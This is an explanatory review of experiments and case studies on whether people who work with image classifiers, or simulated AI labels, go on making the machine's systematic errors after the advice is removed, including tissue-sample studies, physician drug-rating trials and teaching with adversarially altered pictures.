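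Hua's results show how a harmful effect on some images can disappear in an overall improvement. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% with advice. Participants switched to the system's answer in 1,513 of 9,288 decisions when it was right (16.3%) and in 138 of 774 when it was wrong (17.8%). Weighting these by how often the system was right and wrong gives

0.923 × 16.3 − 0.077 × 17.8 ≈ 13.7 percentage points

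This is almost exactly the observed gain. On average, a piece of wrong advice hurt participants slightly more than a piece of right advice helped them, and they gained overall only because right advice was twelve times as common. If a classifier's mistakes are systematic, the harm falls entirely on one kind of image, such as spiders on beaches.

The participants also rejected much of the system's correct advice. Their first answers were wrong on about a third of the pairs the system got right, and judging by the counts, they accepted only about half of these corrections. Their accuracy therefore stayed well below the 92.3% they could have reached by always agreeing with the system. Hua and colleagues cite another experiment in which the system made no errors and people still did not reach 100%.

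Seeing a program fail can make people more reluctant to use it. In the introduction to *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), Vicente and Matute review studies in which people who saw an AI make mistakes from the start followed its advice less afterwards. They warn that a bad first impression can also lead people to reject useful advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* cites a senior radiologist who said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust newer AI as a result.

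The size of the effects in the medical experiments may depend partly on users' first impressions of the classifier. To build trust, Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed their radiologists five correct findings before the first session. Users who had met an obvious error early on might have followed the classifier less, but they might also have benefited less from it.

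### An influence without any displayed answer

In one experiment, people's own judgements got worse even though they made each one before seeing the classifier's answer. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested whether people could learn to predict an image classifier's mistakes. The classifier sorted photographs into those related to baseball and those that were not, most of which showed other sports. For each photograph, 149 online participants first said whether they thought it was related to baseball, then predicted the classifier's answer, and then saw the actual answer.

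Participants saw three blocks of 20 photographs. The control group saw each photograph alone throughout. From the second block onwards, the other group also saw a row of four similar pictures underneath. To choose these, the researchers summarised each picture as 4,096 numbers from the classifier's network, reduced those to a position on a two-dimensional map and took the four nearest neighbours. They selected photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other category, so a soccer match might appear above several baseball games.

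Seeing the neighbours helped people predict the classifier's answers slightly. In the last block, the group that saw them got 14.3 of 20 predictions right, compared with 12.8 for the control group. But the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so anyone who always predicted that it would answer correctly would have scored 14.

Glasgow and colleagues found that the neighbours affected people's own answers, which they had not expected. Over the whole experiment, the group that saw the neighbours classified 94.9% of the photographs correctly, compared with 98.1% for the control group. The group scored 98.9% in the first block, before the neighbours appeared, then 92.4% and 93.4% with them on the screen, while the control group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 56% of the group gave the right answer, compared with 99% of the controls.

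Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to judge the pictures somewhat as the machine did. A simpler explanation is that the neighbours influenced each decision directly, because people could see them while deciding. Someone unsure about an odd photograph might reasonably take four baseball pictures below it as a hint. Some participants may also have confused the question about their own view with the one about the classifier's. The control group learned the classifier's answer after every photograph, and its accuracy did not fall even though 18 of those answers were wrong. On such easy pictures, seeing a classifier's mistakes afterwards apparently did not make people repeat them within one session.

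Glasgow and colleagues didn't include a final unaided phase, so their result cannot show whether the errors would have continued once the advice was removed. The experiments with mammograms, aneurysms, faces and hospital patients cannot show this either, because none of them compared people who had previously used the advice with people who had never had it.

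## Do people keep making the machine's errors after it is taken away?

People do keep making the machine's errors, at least for the next few minutes. In three experiments, researchers gave people a simulated AI that always misjudged one kind of image, then took it away. These people then made the AI's error 13 to 26 percentage points more often than people who had worked alone, and they got no worse at judging most other images. All three experiments used the same simple task and came from the same small circle of researchers. They are good evidence that adoption can happen, but much weaker evidence of how common it is or how long it lasts.

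### Wrong labels on an easy task

Vicente and Matute's first experiment tested whether people would follow wrong labels on a task they could do well alone, so it had no unaided phase. The participants, 169 psychology students, judged whether dark or light cells were more common in 60 of the invented tissue samples, ten each with 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 80% dark cells.

The researchers randomly assigned 85 of the students to see a coloured "positive" or "negative" label above each sample. Only the labels on the ten samples with 40% dark cells were wrong. None of these samples appeared in the first ten trials, so the AI's first ten labels were all correct.

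The aided students misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten problem samples, and the unaided students 0.69. (The paper's table of error rates gives slightly lower figures, 19% and 6%.) Neither group misjudged more than 3% of the samples at any other proportion, so the labels misled people even though the task was easy.

Students who made more of these errors also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.56. Trust may have led them to follow the labels. But following the labels could also have led to higher ratings, because a student who accepts a wrong label has no reason to rate the AI lower for it.

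### After the labels disappear

The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added an unaided phase. While the aided group could see the labels, it misjudged 35% of the problem samples, compared with 6% for the unaided group. The aided group also made more errors on the last five problem samples than on the first five. They seem to have relied on the labels more over time, although 58% of them later said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice.

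In the unaided phase, the previously aided group made errors on the five problem samples 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the group that had always worked alone. The standard deviations in the paper give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 20 percentage points for the difference.

The aided group's error rate was 29 points higher than the other group's while the labels were displayed, and 13 points higher after they were removed. People therefore made more than half of the extra errors only because they were following the labels.

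Deskilling cannot explain the errors that remained, because they did not extend to the samples with 60% dark cells, which the AI had labelled correctly. In the unaided phase, the previously aided group misjudged 2% of these samples and the other group misjudged 3%.

The error rate rose slightly, from 0% to 2%, on samples with 30% dark cells, although the AI had labelled those correctly too. These samples are on the same side of the boundary as the problem samples, so people may have changed the proportion of dark cells at which they switched from one answer to the other.

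Five other samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so had no right answer. For these, the previously aided group also favored the answer that the AI had wrongly given for the problem samples, choosing it 2.91 times out of five on average, compared with 2.15 for the other group. They had apparently extended the error to images on which they had never seen the AI make it. The errors on the problem samples are stronger evidence, though, because people made them against a rule that they had just learned and could apply.

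An average error rate of 18% does not mean that everyone made the error about one time in five. If each person had the same 18% chance of an error on each of the five samples, individual error rates would have a standard deviation of

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 5) ≈ 0.17

or 17 points. If 18% of people always made the error and the rest never did, the standard deviation would be about 38 points. The actual figure was 31. This is close to what one would see if 30% of people made the error on 60% of the samples and everyone else judged all of them correctly. Adoption was probably strong in a minority and weak or absent in most people.

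### Does working alone first protect people?

In the third experiment, 98 people started with the AI and then worked alone, while 99 did the reverse. Each phase had 40 samples, ten of which had 40% dark cells, and the screen showed whether the AI was on or off. Vicente and Matute expected that people who had first done the task alone would better resist the AI's errors.

Working alone first gave people no clear protection from the AI's errors. This group misjudged 7% of the problem samples when working alone. Once they were given the AI, the rate rose to 37%, the same as in the group that had started with it. The margin of error allows for a protective effect of up to about 11 points. Even so, many people gave up a judgement they had been making correctly a few minutes earlier.

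Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably protect participants either. At the end, 80.7% said they had detected errors in its advice. Even if the other 19.3% had followed every wrong label, they would account for only about 19 points of the 37% error rate, so people who had noticed mistakes must have produced the rest. Some of them may have spotted only one or two errors, without seeing that the AI was wrong on every sample of one kind.

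The group that had started with the AI misjudged 33% of the problem samples after it was removed. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the errors did not fall at that point. Their test compared the last five problem samples with the AI and the first five without it, and gave a p-value of 0.085, so it could have missed a moderate fall. The error rate also did not change significantly between the first and second halves of the ten unaided problem samples, so there is no clear sign that the error wore off with practice.

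Everyone in this experiment used the AI at some point, so the nearest comparison for the 33% is the 7% that the other group misjudged before it had seen the AI. That group made those judgments at the start of the session, when people were fresh. But tiredness probably explains little of the 26-point gap, because people who worked alone throughout the second experiment misjudged 6% at the beginning and 5% at the end.

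The other samples showed much the same pattern as before. People who had used the AI misjudged 1% of the samples with 60% dark cells, compared with 4% for people who had not yet used it. On samples with 30% dark cells, the error rates were 5% and 0%, respectively. On the five evenly split samples, people who had used the AI gave its answer an average of 3.72 times, compared with 2.65 for those who had not.

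Unlike in the first two experiments, the people who made the most errors did not rate the AI as more helpful or more accurate, with correlations close to zero. Trust in the AI may therefore matter less than those experiments suggested.

### Medical students

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the second experiment with 86 first- and third-year medical students. Half worked with the AI for 60 samples and half worked alone. Both groups then judged 25 samples without help. The instructions described the AI as a recently developed aid for doctors and gave no information about its accuracy. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was right.

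The aided students misjudged 35% of the problem samples while using the AI and 26% after it was taken away. The unaided students misjudged 1% in each phase. The table shows these results alongside those of the two earlier experiments that had an unaided phase. In each cell, the first figure is for the people who had used the AI and the second is for the comparison group, who worked alone.

| Experiment | Problem samples, AI's label on display | Problem samples, unaided phase | Evenly split samples judged the AI's way, unaided phase |
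|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | 35% and 6% | 18% and 5% | 58% and 43% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | 37% and 7% | 33% and 7% | 74% and 53% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 35% and 1% | 26% and 1% | 76% and 39% |

The labels had a similar effect in all three experiments while people could see them. After the labels were removed, the share of the extra errors that remained varied much more, from 45% in the second experiment to 74% among the medical students and 87% in the third experiment. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the samples in the third experiment and on a sixth in the others, which may explain some of the variation. It can't explain all of it, because the medical students saw the same mixture of samples as the participants in the second experiment. With groups of this size, chance may also account for part of the variation.

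In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) criticise the statistical tests in the medical-student study for treating every answer as independent, although each student gave several. A student who misjudges one problem sample is likely to misjudge the next, so 215 answers from 43 students contain less information than answers from 215 different people.

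This flaw does not overturn the result for the problem samples. In the most extreme case, each student would have misjudged either all five samples or none. An error rate of 26% would then mean that about 11 of the 43 previously aided students misjudged all five, compared with at most one student in the other group. If the AI had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 experiments.

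The criticism weakens a second finding more. On samples that the AI had labelled correctly, the previously aided students made almost no errors in the unaided phase, while the other group misjudged 2%. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a small lasting benefit of accurate advice. But 2% of the 645 answers is only about 13 errors, and a few careless students could have made them all. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues add that a single shift in the decision criterion could raise errors on one side of the boundary and lower them on the other. The apparent benefit may therefore be another effect of the same adopted error.

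Students who rated the AI as more helpful made more of its errors, both while using it (a rank correlation of 0.74) and after it was taken away (0.63). The researchers also asked all the students how much they trusted AI advice in health care generally, and found no difference between the groups, even though the aided students had worked with an AI that was wrong on one sample in six.

The participants' medical training is little reason to give the result more weight, because a medical degree does not help someone tell whether a square contains more pink cells than yellow ones. Vicente and colleagues thought the students might take a diagnostic task more seriously than other people and check the AI more carefully, but the results showed no sign of this.

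### Errors that begin with people

The AI's error in these experiments was invented, and people working alone rarely made it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines biases that people and machines pass back and forth. It reports that, in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, interacting with AI systems made people's own biases stronger.

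Suppose that people call evenly split samples "positive" 55% of the time, and that a program trained on their answers does so 65% of the time. Someone who uses the program might then move from 55% to 60%. Only the increase would count as adoption, and it would be hard to notice because the program would only strengthen a bias people already had.

Glickman and Sharot found significantly more amplification of bias when people interacted with AI than when they interacted with other people. They attribute this to both AI systems' tendency to amplify biases and how people perceive AI. If only the first cause were at work, equally biased advice from a person might have just as much influence.

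This helps to reconcile the result with Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment, which gave volunteers the same labels and varied only whether they were said to come from a person or a computer. The labels had about the same effect in both cases.

Vicente and colleagues cite work by a separate research group, Glickman and Sharot, as evidence that people can adopt biases from AI in other tasks. But that work does not repeat the test with tissue samples, and a general increase in bias is harder to trace to particular errors than a wrong answer on one known kind of image.

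### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In the experiments with tissue samples, people never found out which of their answers were wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would reject an AI's classification when the results of their own decisions contradicted it. The task involved no images. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for the same invented disease. The AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

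The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

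| | Patients labelled "high": share treated | Patients labelled "low": share treated | "High": rated effectiveness | "Low": rated effectiveness | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug that did nothing | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high" label and judged it more effective for those patients. In the first experiment, they also rated the reliability of the AI's classification, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5 even after 60 patients.

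In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions could make the false labels look correct. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "high", so the expected recovery rate in that group was

0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 65%

For the patients labelled "low", the same calculation gives about 48%. Someone who counted recoveries under each label, without separating treated from untreated patients, would have found that the results matched the AI's prediction. The average physician also left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug.

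The second experiment did not have this trap, because 70% of patients in both groups were set to recover whatever the physicians did. But the physicians still rated the drug as more effective for the "high" group. They may have remembered the cases in which they gave the drug and the patient recovered. There would have been about 16 of these in the "high" group and 8 in the "low" group. Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it more highly, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

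Vinas and colleagues predicted that physicians with a more favourable view of AI would be more influenced by the labels, but neither the physicians' general attitude towards AI nor their rating of this system's reliability had a significant effect. Stated trust also poorly predicted who would be misled in Vicente and Matute's third experiment.

Some deference to the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and their training encourages them to rely on established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to. Deference is harder to justify for the drug that did nothing, since the physicians' own patients recovered equally often without it.

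The study also can't show whether the physicians adopted the AI's error. Every patient had a label, so there was no unaided phase and no group that treated unlabelled patients. Even the final questions asked about "high" and "low" patients separately, which reminded the physicians of the AI's categories. A test of adoption would need new patients without labels, and a visible trait, such as age, that had earlier been associated with the "high" label. Physicians who had adopted the error would then favour patients with that trait.

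### A few minutes later

Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their unaided phase came straight after the aided one, as did the medical students'. An error that lasts ten minutes could matter if a hospital's software fails mid-session, but only an error that lasts days or weeks could change how someone works in general. Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a washout period, a break long enough for temporary effects to fade.

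An experiment on a different kind of learning measured how long people retain what an AI has taught them. Corbett and Tangen tried to correct 375 people's misconceptions about psychology, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the results. Some participants talked with an AI that argued against their misconception, and others had a neutral conversation with one. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the misconception was about 37 points lower in the first group than in the second immediately afterwards, 30 points lower after ten days and 21 after two months.

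More than half of the effect lasted for two months. But these people had followed a personal argument about a belief they held strongly. The participants in the tissue experiments had only seen labels above pictures, so a habit they picked up from those labels might fade much faster.

The same experiment shows why a follow-up needs its own comparison group. About half of the narrowing in the gap between the groups occurred because belief in the misconception also fell over the two months among people who had the neutral conversation. In a test of adoption, the gap could likewise shrink because the unaided group changed, even if the people who had used the classifier kept making its errors.

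### When people learn which answers were right

Feedback could make people less likely to adopt the machine's errors, because someone who learns that a sample was negative has a reason to stop calling such samples positive. In 2026, Federico Cabitza and Lucia Vicente, two of the researchers behind the medical-student study, tested how feedback affected later unaided decisions. They had 289 medical students diagnose simulated cases, some of which depended on a criterion nobody had explained to them. One group received the AI's advice alone, another also saw how confident the AI was, and a third learned after every case whether they and the AI had been right.

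Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 221 students in these three groups. On unaided cases that depended on the hidden criterion, the feedback group was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 48.0% for advice alone and 46.2% for advice with confidence. On cases that depended on the criteria they had been taught, the feedback group did worst, at 74.2%, compared with 78.3% for advice alone and 80.1% for advice with confidence. Overall accuracy was almost the same in all three groups.

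The right answer to every hidden-criterion case was "positive", so the feedback group may have learned the criterion or may just have become more likely to answer "positive". The researchers also assigned students to groups by month of birth, which is probably close to random but not truly random. Feedback seems to change what people carry over from work with an AI. Cabitza and Vicente's experiment measured how well students learned a correct criterion, so it doesn't show whether feedback would have stopped people from adopting the error in the tissue samples.

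### A simulated AI and a single visual rule

The simplicity of the tissue task makes adoption easier to detect but the results harder to generalise. The participants had learned the rule only minutes before and had no knowledge from outside the experiment to check it against. Someone who has been able to tell spiders from crabs since childhood may be much harder to influence. But a volunteer learning to identify an unfamiliar species from a classifier's labels may be even less able to recognise its mistakes than the participants, who at least knew the rule.

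The simulated AI was also wrong on every problem sample, and these made up between a sixth and a quarter of all samples. A real classifier might make a particular systematic error on one picture in a hundred, and label some pictures of that kind correctly. People would then have fewer chances to learn the error, and would sometimes see the correct label on a similar picture. They would also have fewer chances to notice the error.

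The two studies that found adoption of a known error share two authors and a set of images. When the medical-student study appeared in 2025, its team knew of only one earlier study, Vicente and Matute's own, that had tested whether people working unassisted apply a biased criterion they learned from an AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports Vicente and Matute's later experiments on whether warnings reduce the effect.

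That paper also cites a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, who reported that a group of clinicians had unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions about a kidney condition in children. They believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. This is closer to ordinary work than judging coloured squares, but a case study cannot show how the same clinicians would have decided if they had never seen the model. Picking up a model's criteria also isn't the same as picking up its errors, since mostly sound criteria could improve a clinician's unaided decisions.

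## Which machine errors can a person learn, and how?

People who had used the simulated AI kept making its error after it was removed, but the error rates alone don't show why. They may have lowered their decision criterion, so that fewer dark cells were enough for them to answer "positive". They may have learned to associate a certain look with a certain label. Or they may have stopped examining the samples while the AI supplied labels, and been slow to start again. The results so far fit a lowered criterion best, though probably not for everyone. Under all three explanations, people are unlikely to learn an error whose trigger they cannot see.

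### Three things that could last

Many classifications depend on an amount, such as the share of dark cells in a sample or how irregular a mole's edge is. Someone who keeps seeing an AI call borderline samples positive may start to need less evidence to call a sample positive. Vicente and Matute lean towards this explanation of their results.

A person can learn to link a visible cue with a label, and that link can mislead them even when the case is not borderline. After seeing many small animals on sand labelled "crab", a volunteer might write "crab" under a beach spider that they would have recognised at once in a garden. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the clinicians in the kidney case study seem to have guessed the model's criteria, and they may have learned links of this kind.

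Vicente and colleagues suggest that people learn from a machine nobody built as a teacher because they readily copy anyone with a reputation for skill and tend to treat computers as social actors. As an example, the researchers cite an analysis of Go players, whose own decisions became more accurate and more creative after the program AlphaGo appeared. The medical students also had little else to learn from because they got no feedback, and most of the AI's labels agreed with what they could see for themselves.

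The remaining explanation, which Vicente and Matute also consider, is that attention returns slowly. A coloured label takes less effort to read than a square of 2,500 cells, so people may stop examining the squares and need time to start again.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| What lasts | New images | After a delay | When people learn the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved criterion | More errors in the AI's direction near the boundary, fewer in the other direction | Errors continue until something reminds the person where the boundary is | Correcting a few borderline images should also correct the others |
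| Learned link | Errors wherever the cue appears, even on otherwise easy images | Errors fade as the person forgets the link | Correction helps with that cue only |
| Slow return of attention | Errors in both directions on any image that needs a careful look | Errors disappear after a few images or a short break | Any correction should prompt a closer look, even one about an unrelated image |

The tissue experiments mainly test the predictions for new images, because they included neither a delay nor feedback. Vicente and Matute give two reasons for doubting that slow attention fully explains the results. If it did, errors would have fallen steadily during the unaided phase, and people would not have favoured the AI's answer on evenly split samples. The first reason is weak, because their test could have missed a moderate fall. The second is stronger, and a simple calculation provides a third.

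### An illustration with two colours

The numbers in this calculation are assumptions, chosen to be simple. Suppose that a person's impression of the share of dark cells is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which is the person's judgement noise. The person answers "positive" whenever the impression is above their criterion k. For a sample with d per cent dark cells,

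share of "positive" answers = Φ((d − k) / 5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With the correct criterion of 50%, the person wrongly calls 2.3% of the samples with 40% dark cells positive, and calls half of the evenly split ones positive.

If everyone's criterion moves to 45%, errors on the 40% samples rise to Φ(−1), or about 16%, and Φ(1), or about 84%, of the evenly split samples go the AI's way. But suppose instead that one person in six moves to 35%, and the rest behave like the people in Vicente and Matute's second experiment who never had the AI. Those people made errors on 5% of the 40% samples and judged 43% of the evenly split samples the AI's way. The averages are then

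40% samples: 1/6 × 84% + 5/6 × 5% ≈ 18%

evenly split samples: 1/6 × 99.9% + 5/6 × 43% ≈ 52%

The same formula can represent careless looking as more noise. In one case in the table, the noise doubles to 10 points and the criterion stays at 50%.

| | Errors, 30% dark | Errors, 40% dark | Evenly split, judged the AI's way | Errors, 60% dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's criterion moves to 45% | 0.1% | 16% | 84% | 0.1% |
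| One person in six moves to 35% | 2.6% | 18% | 52% | 2.5% |
| Everyone looks less carefully | 2.3% | 16% | 50% | 16% |
| Second experiment, people who had used the AI | 2% | 18% | 58% | 2% |

The last column shows that careless looking can't be the whole explanation, although slow attention might have made some people more likely to fall back on an answer they had learned from the AI.

The observed figures are closest to what we would expect if a minority of participants shifted a lot, which would also produce the wide spread in individual error rates in that experiment.

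The results of the other two experiments are less clear-cut. For each experiment, the next table compares the model's prediction for the evenly split samples with what people did, with the amount of movement set so that the model reproduces the errors on the 40% samples. In the minority version, the people who move always go to 35%, and the rest behave like the comparison group.

| Experiment | Evenly split, if everyone moves | Evenly split, if a minority moves | Evenly split, observed |
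|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, second | 86% | 52% (16% of people move) | 58% |
| Vicente and Matute, third | 94% | 69% (34% move) | 74% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 91% | 57% (30% move) | 76% |

The medical students fall about halfway between the two versions. If 30% of them had moved to 35%, they should also have misjudged about 5% of the samples with 30% dark cells, but they made almost no errors on any kind of sample the AI had labelled correctly. A smaller move by more students fits the results better. For example, if half had moved to 40%, the model gives 26% errors on the problem samples, as observed, and 68% on the evenly split ones.

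Each person's answers would largely settle how many people moved. In the second experiment, each person judged five problem samples without the AI. If everyone had moved to 45%, about 3 in 100 would have misjudged three or more of them, compared with about 16 in 100 if one person in six had moved to 35%. Vicente and Matute have made their data public, so anyone can count how many people misjudged three or more.

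The model is too simple in at least one respect, because it assumes that people who never used the AI all have the same criterion. If they did, each person would have given a mix of answers on the five evenly split samples, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 answers across people. The standard deviation in the second experiment was 2.02, so many people gave the same answer nearly every time. They apparently had a habitual answer for unclear samples even without the AI. Some of what looks like a moved criterion may be a change in this habit.

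It's also unclear why the criterion would move so far. In the second experiment the AI gave one of the two answers for 40 of the 60 samples, although it was right for only 30. Someone who came to expect that answer twice as often as the other would have good reason to give it more readily. For a person choosing between samples with 40% and 60% dark cells, however, the best adjustment would be only

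(5² / 20) × ln 2 ≈ 0.9 percentage points

where 20 is the distance between the two kinds of sample. A changed expectation about how common the disease is therefore explains little of a move to 45%, and still less of a move to 35%.

The AI's errors in the tissue task were all on samples close to the boundary, so the results can't show whether people moved their criterion or learned to link a particular look with "positive". Someone might have learned that squares with slightly more light cells than dark ones are "positive" without changing how they judged any others. Testing people on samples with 45% dark cells would help. They should make more errors on these than on the 40% samples if they moved their criterion, and fewer if they linked the look of the 40% samples with "positive". A cleaner experiment would make the AI wrong only on samples with a feature unrelated to the proportion of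 dark cells, such as a blue border.

### Help and harm from the same change

Moving a person's criterion also affects how they classify images that the AI labelled correctly. In the illustration, moving everyone's criterion from 50% to 45% raises errors on the 40% samples by about 14 points but lowers errors on the 60% samples from 2.3% to 0.1%. The medical students may be an example, since they seemed to keep a small benefit along with the error.

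Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use this case to argue that a single measure of accuracy can miss what people take away from working with an AI. They call what a person carries forward the "residual human state". It may include skill, strategies of judgement, willingness to rely on AI, motivation, learned biases and control over one's own decisions. They define the effect of an AI by comparison with a different history:

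residual effect at time τ = state at τ after working with the AI − state at τ after the comparison history

A study can compare people who used the AI with people who worked alone or received a different kind of help. Without such a comparison, a drop in performance after the AI is removed is weak evidence that people learned its errors, since they may just be missing a useful tool.

In their framework, help and harm can persist together, and a single shift in a person's criterion could produce both. Among the medical students, the harm was far larger than the help because people working alone made so few errors that there was little left to improve.

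Whether the move to 45% reduces people's total errors depends on which images they see. In the illustration, the move would reduce them if samples with 60% dark cells were more than about six times as common as samples with 40%. People could then adopt a machine's systematic error and still become more accurate overall.

How well people perform with an AI is also a poor guide to what they retain without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which an AI mathematics tutor raised practice scores by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an exam without the tutor a few minutes later, the students who had used it did not score detectably better or worse than the others. In the tissue experiments, people followed the labels to about the same extent each time but retained quite different shares of the error.

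### When the trigger is invisible

A person can reproduce a classifier's error on new images only if they can recognize, consciously or not, the kind of image that produces it. They can do this for errors that depend on the background or on whether some quantity passes a threshold, and for confusions between look-alikes. Agarwal and colleagues found that look-alikes were a much more common source of CLIP's mistakes on ordinary photographs than backgrounds. A user who had seen many siamangs labelled "chimpanzee" might start to need less evidence before calling an animal a chimpanzee.

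People are more likely to learn a classifier's error if they see it often and know too little to recognize it as a mistake. They may not learn it just because they can see the feature that causes it. For example, a classifier may label an apple "library" because someone has stuck a note with that word on it, but a user who can see the apple and read the note has good reason to reject the label.

Hidden pixel changes mostly fail the condition. Let s(x) stand for everything a person can take in from a picture x. If an attack adds a change δ that the person cannot detect at all, then

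s(x + δ) = s(x)

and any rule the person has learned gives the same answer for both pictures. No amount of practice could teach them to call the altered pandas gibbons and the unaltered ones pandas.

People who can't see an attacker's changes to a photograph could still learn from the label the classifier gives it. If an attacker alters one panda photograph in ten, the user sees the same kind of animal labelled "panda" nine times and "gibbon" once. The classifier's mistake is systematic, but it looks random to the user. If the attacker alters every photograph of one kind of animal, the user sees the wrong label consistently paired with that animal's appearance. Hardly anyone would start calling pandas gibbons as a result, but a beginner learning to identify moths might well learn the wrong name for a species and then use it for unaltered photographs too. The beginner would have adopted the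 classifier's error by linking the wrong name to the moth's appearance, without seeing the change that caused the error.

The equation is also slightly too strict, since small changes can push people's forced choices a little towards the attacker's target. People might in principle learn to use such faint cues after seeing many labelled examples. No published experiment appears to have had people rely repeatedly on a classifier under adversarial attack and then work without it. Such an experiment would have to include both altered and unaltered versions of the images people label once the classifier is gone. Former users would have learned to respond to the hidden change if they gave the attacker's label more often than people who had never used the classifier, but only for the altered versions. A rise for both versions would mean they had learned a wrong name for the object.

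### Teaching people with altered pictures

The closest evidence comes from *L-WISE* (2024), in which Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues reversed the usual adversarial attack to make each picture a clearer example of what it showed. Using a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, they searched for the small change, within an L2 limit, that most raised the classifier's score for the correct category relative to its average score for the others.

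Online participants learned to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of colon tissue. They classified 128 training pictures, seeing the right answer after each one, and then 40 new, unaltered pictures without feedback. For some groups, the first 96 training pictures included alterations that gradually weakened. Other groups started with pictures the classifier rated as easy, or with pictures that were both easy and altered. The table shows accuracy on the new pictures for two of the tasks, where guessing would give 25%.

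| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 38% |
| Altered | 58% | 45% |
| Easy at first | 49% | 44% |
| Easy at first, and altered | 60% | 47% |

Most groups had only about 30 people, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the altered pictures clearly helped in both tasks, and the benefit carried over to unaltered pictures. People can therefore learn a category from features that a classifier has exaggerated.

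These results support the visibility argument, because the changes affected things people could see, such as the distinctive spots on one moth species' wings, which became larger. The changes were not especially large. The highest L2 limit in the learning tasks was 8, which in a 224 × 224 pixel picture with values from 0 to 1 is a typical change of about 5 of the 255 colour steps. Some attacks alter every value by 8 steps, which gives an L2 size of about 12. Whether people can learn from a change seems to depend more on whether it alters features they use than on its size.

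Talbot and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes calculated from ordinary networks had little effect on people's answers. They don't report teaching people with such changes, which would be the more direct test. If the visibility argument is right, participants should gain almost nothing from that teaching.

Adversarial training reduces the errors a classifier makes under attack, but it may make the remaining errors easier for its users to learn. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacks on a highly robust classifier fooled people in the same way.

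*L-WISE* taught people correct categories with correct feedback, so it does not show that they would learn errors in the same way. Talbot and colleagues see a risk that they would. Strongly altered pictures of harmless moles looked like smooth, uniform blobs, although real ones vary much more. A student who learned from these pictures might mistake an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma. The skin pictures also came mostly from people with pale skin, so the changes could teach students how melanoma looks on pale skin and leave them worse at recognising it on dark skin.

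The choice of pictures could pass on the same bias even if none of the pictures were altered. If the classifier rates melanomas on pale skin as the easiest examples, a student will see mainly those at the start. No single picture would contain a misleading cue, so the student could notice the problem only by asking which pictures were missing.

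## What have studies in hospitals and other workplaces found?

No published field study appears to have shown that people at work adopt a classifier's errors. Researchers have described a nurse who learned to predict a model's output, several cases of people following a machine's wrong answer, and a disputed fall in how much doctors detect on days without their AI. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the tissue experiments.

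To show that people adopt a classifier's errors, a field study needs much the same things as an experiment: a known classifier error, users' decisions on the affected cases before and after they start using the classifier, later cases they decide without it, and a comparison group that never used it. The comparison group has to do the same work over the same months, because patients, equipment and workload change in a real workplace.

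### A nurse who could predict the model

Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, sees up to 100 children a month with hydronephrosis, a kidney condition caused by a blockage in the urinary tract. She studies their ultrasound images for signs of an obstruction that needs surgery, and sends some of the children for an invasive nuclear scan. She also oversaw a model that predicts the condition's severity from the ultrasound. The model was in a silent trial, in which it processed real patients' images but its output did not inform their care. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, Rickard began to anticipate how the model would classify an image. Over three years, the share of children she sent for the scan fell from 80% to 58%.

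Jethro Kwong and colleagues, who described the case in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2024, call this "induced belief revision". In its data-induced form, clinicians develop an unconscious intuition from collecting and labelling data. In its model-induced form, they repeatedly see a model's inputs and outputs and come to anticipate its predictions for new patients.

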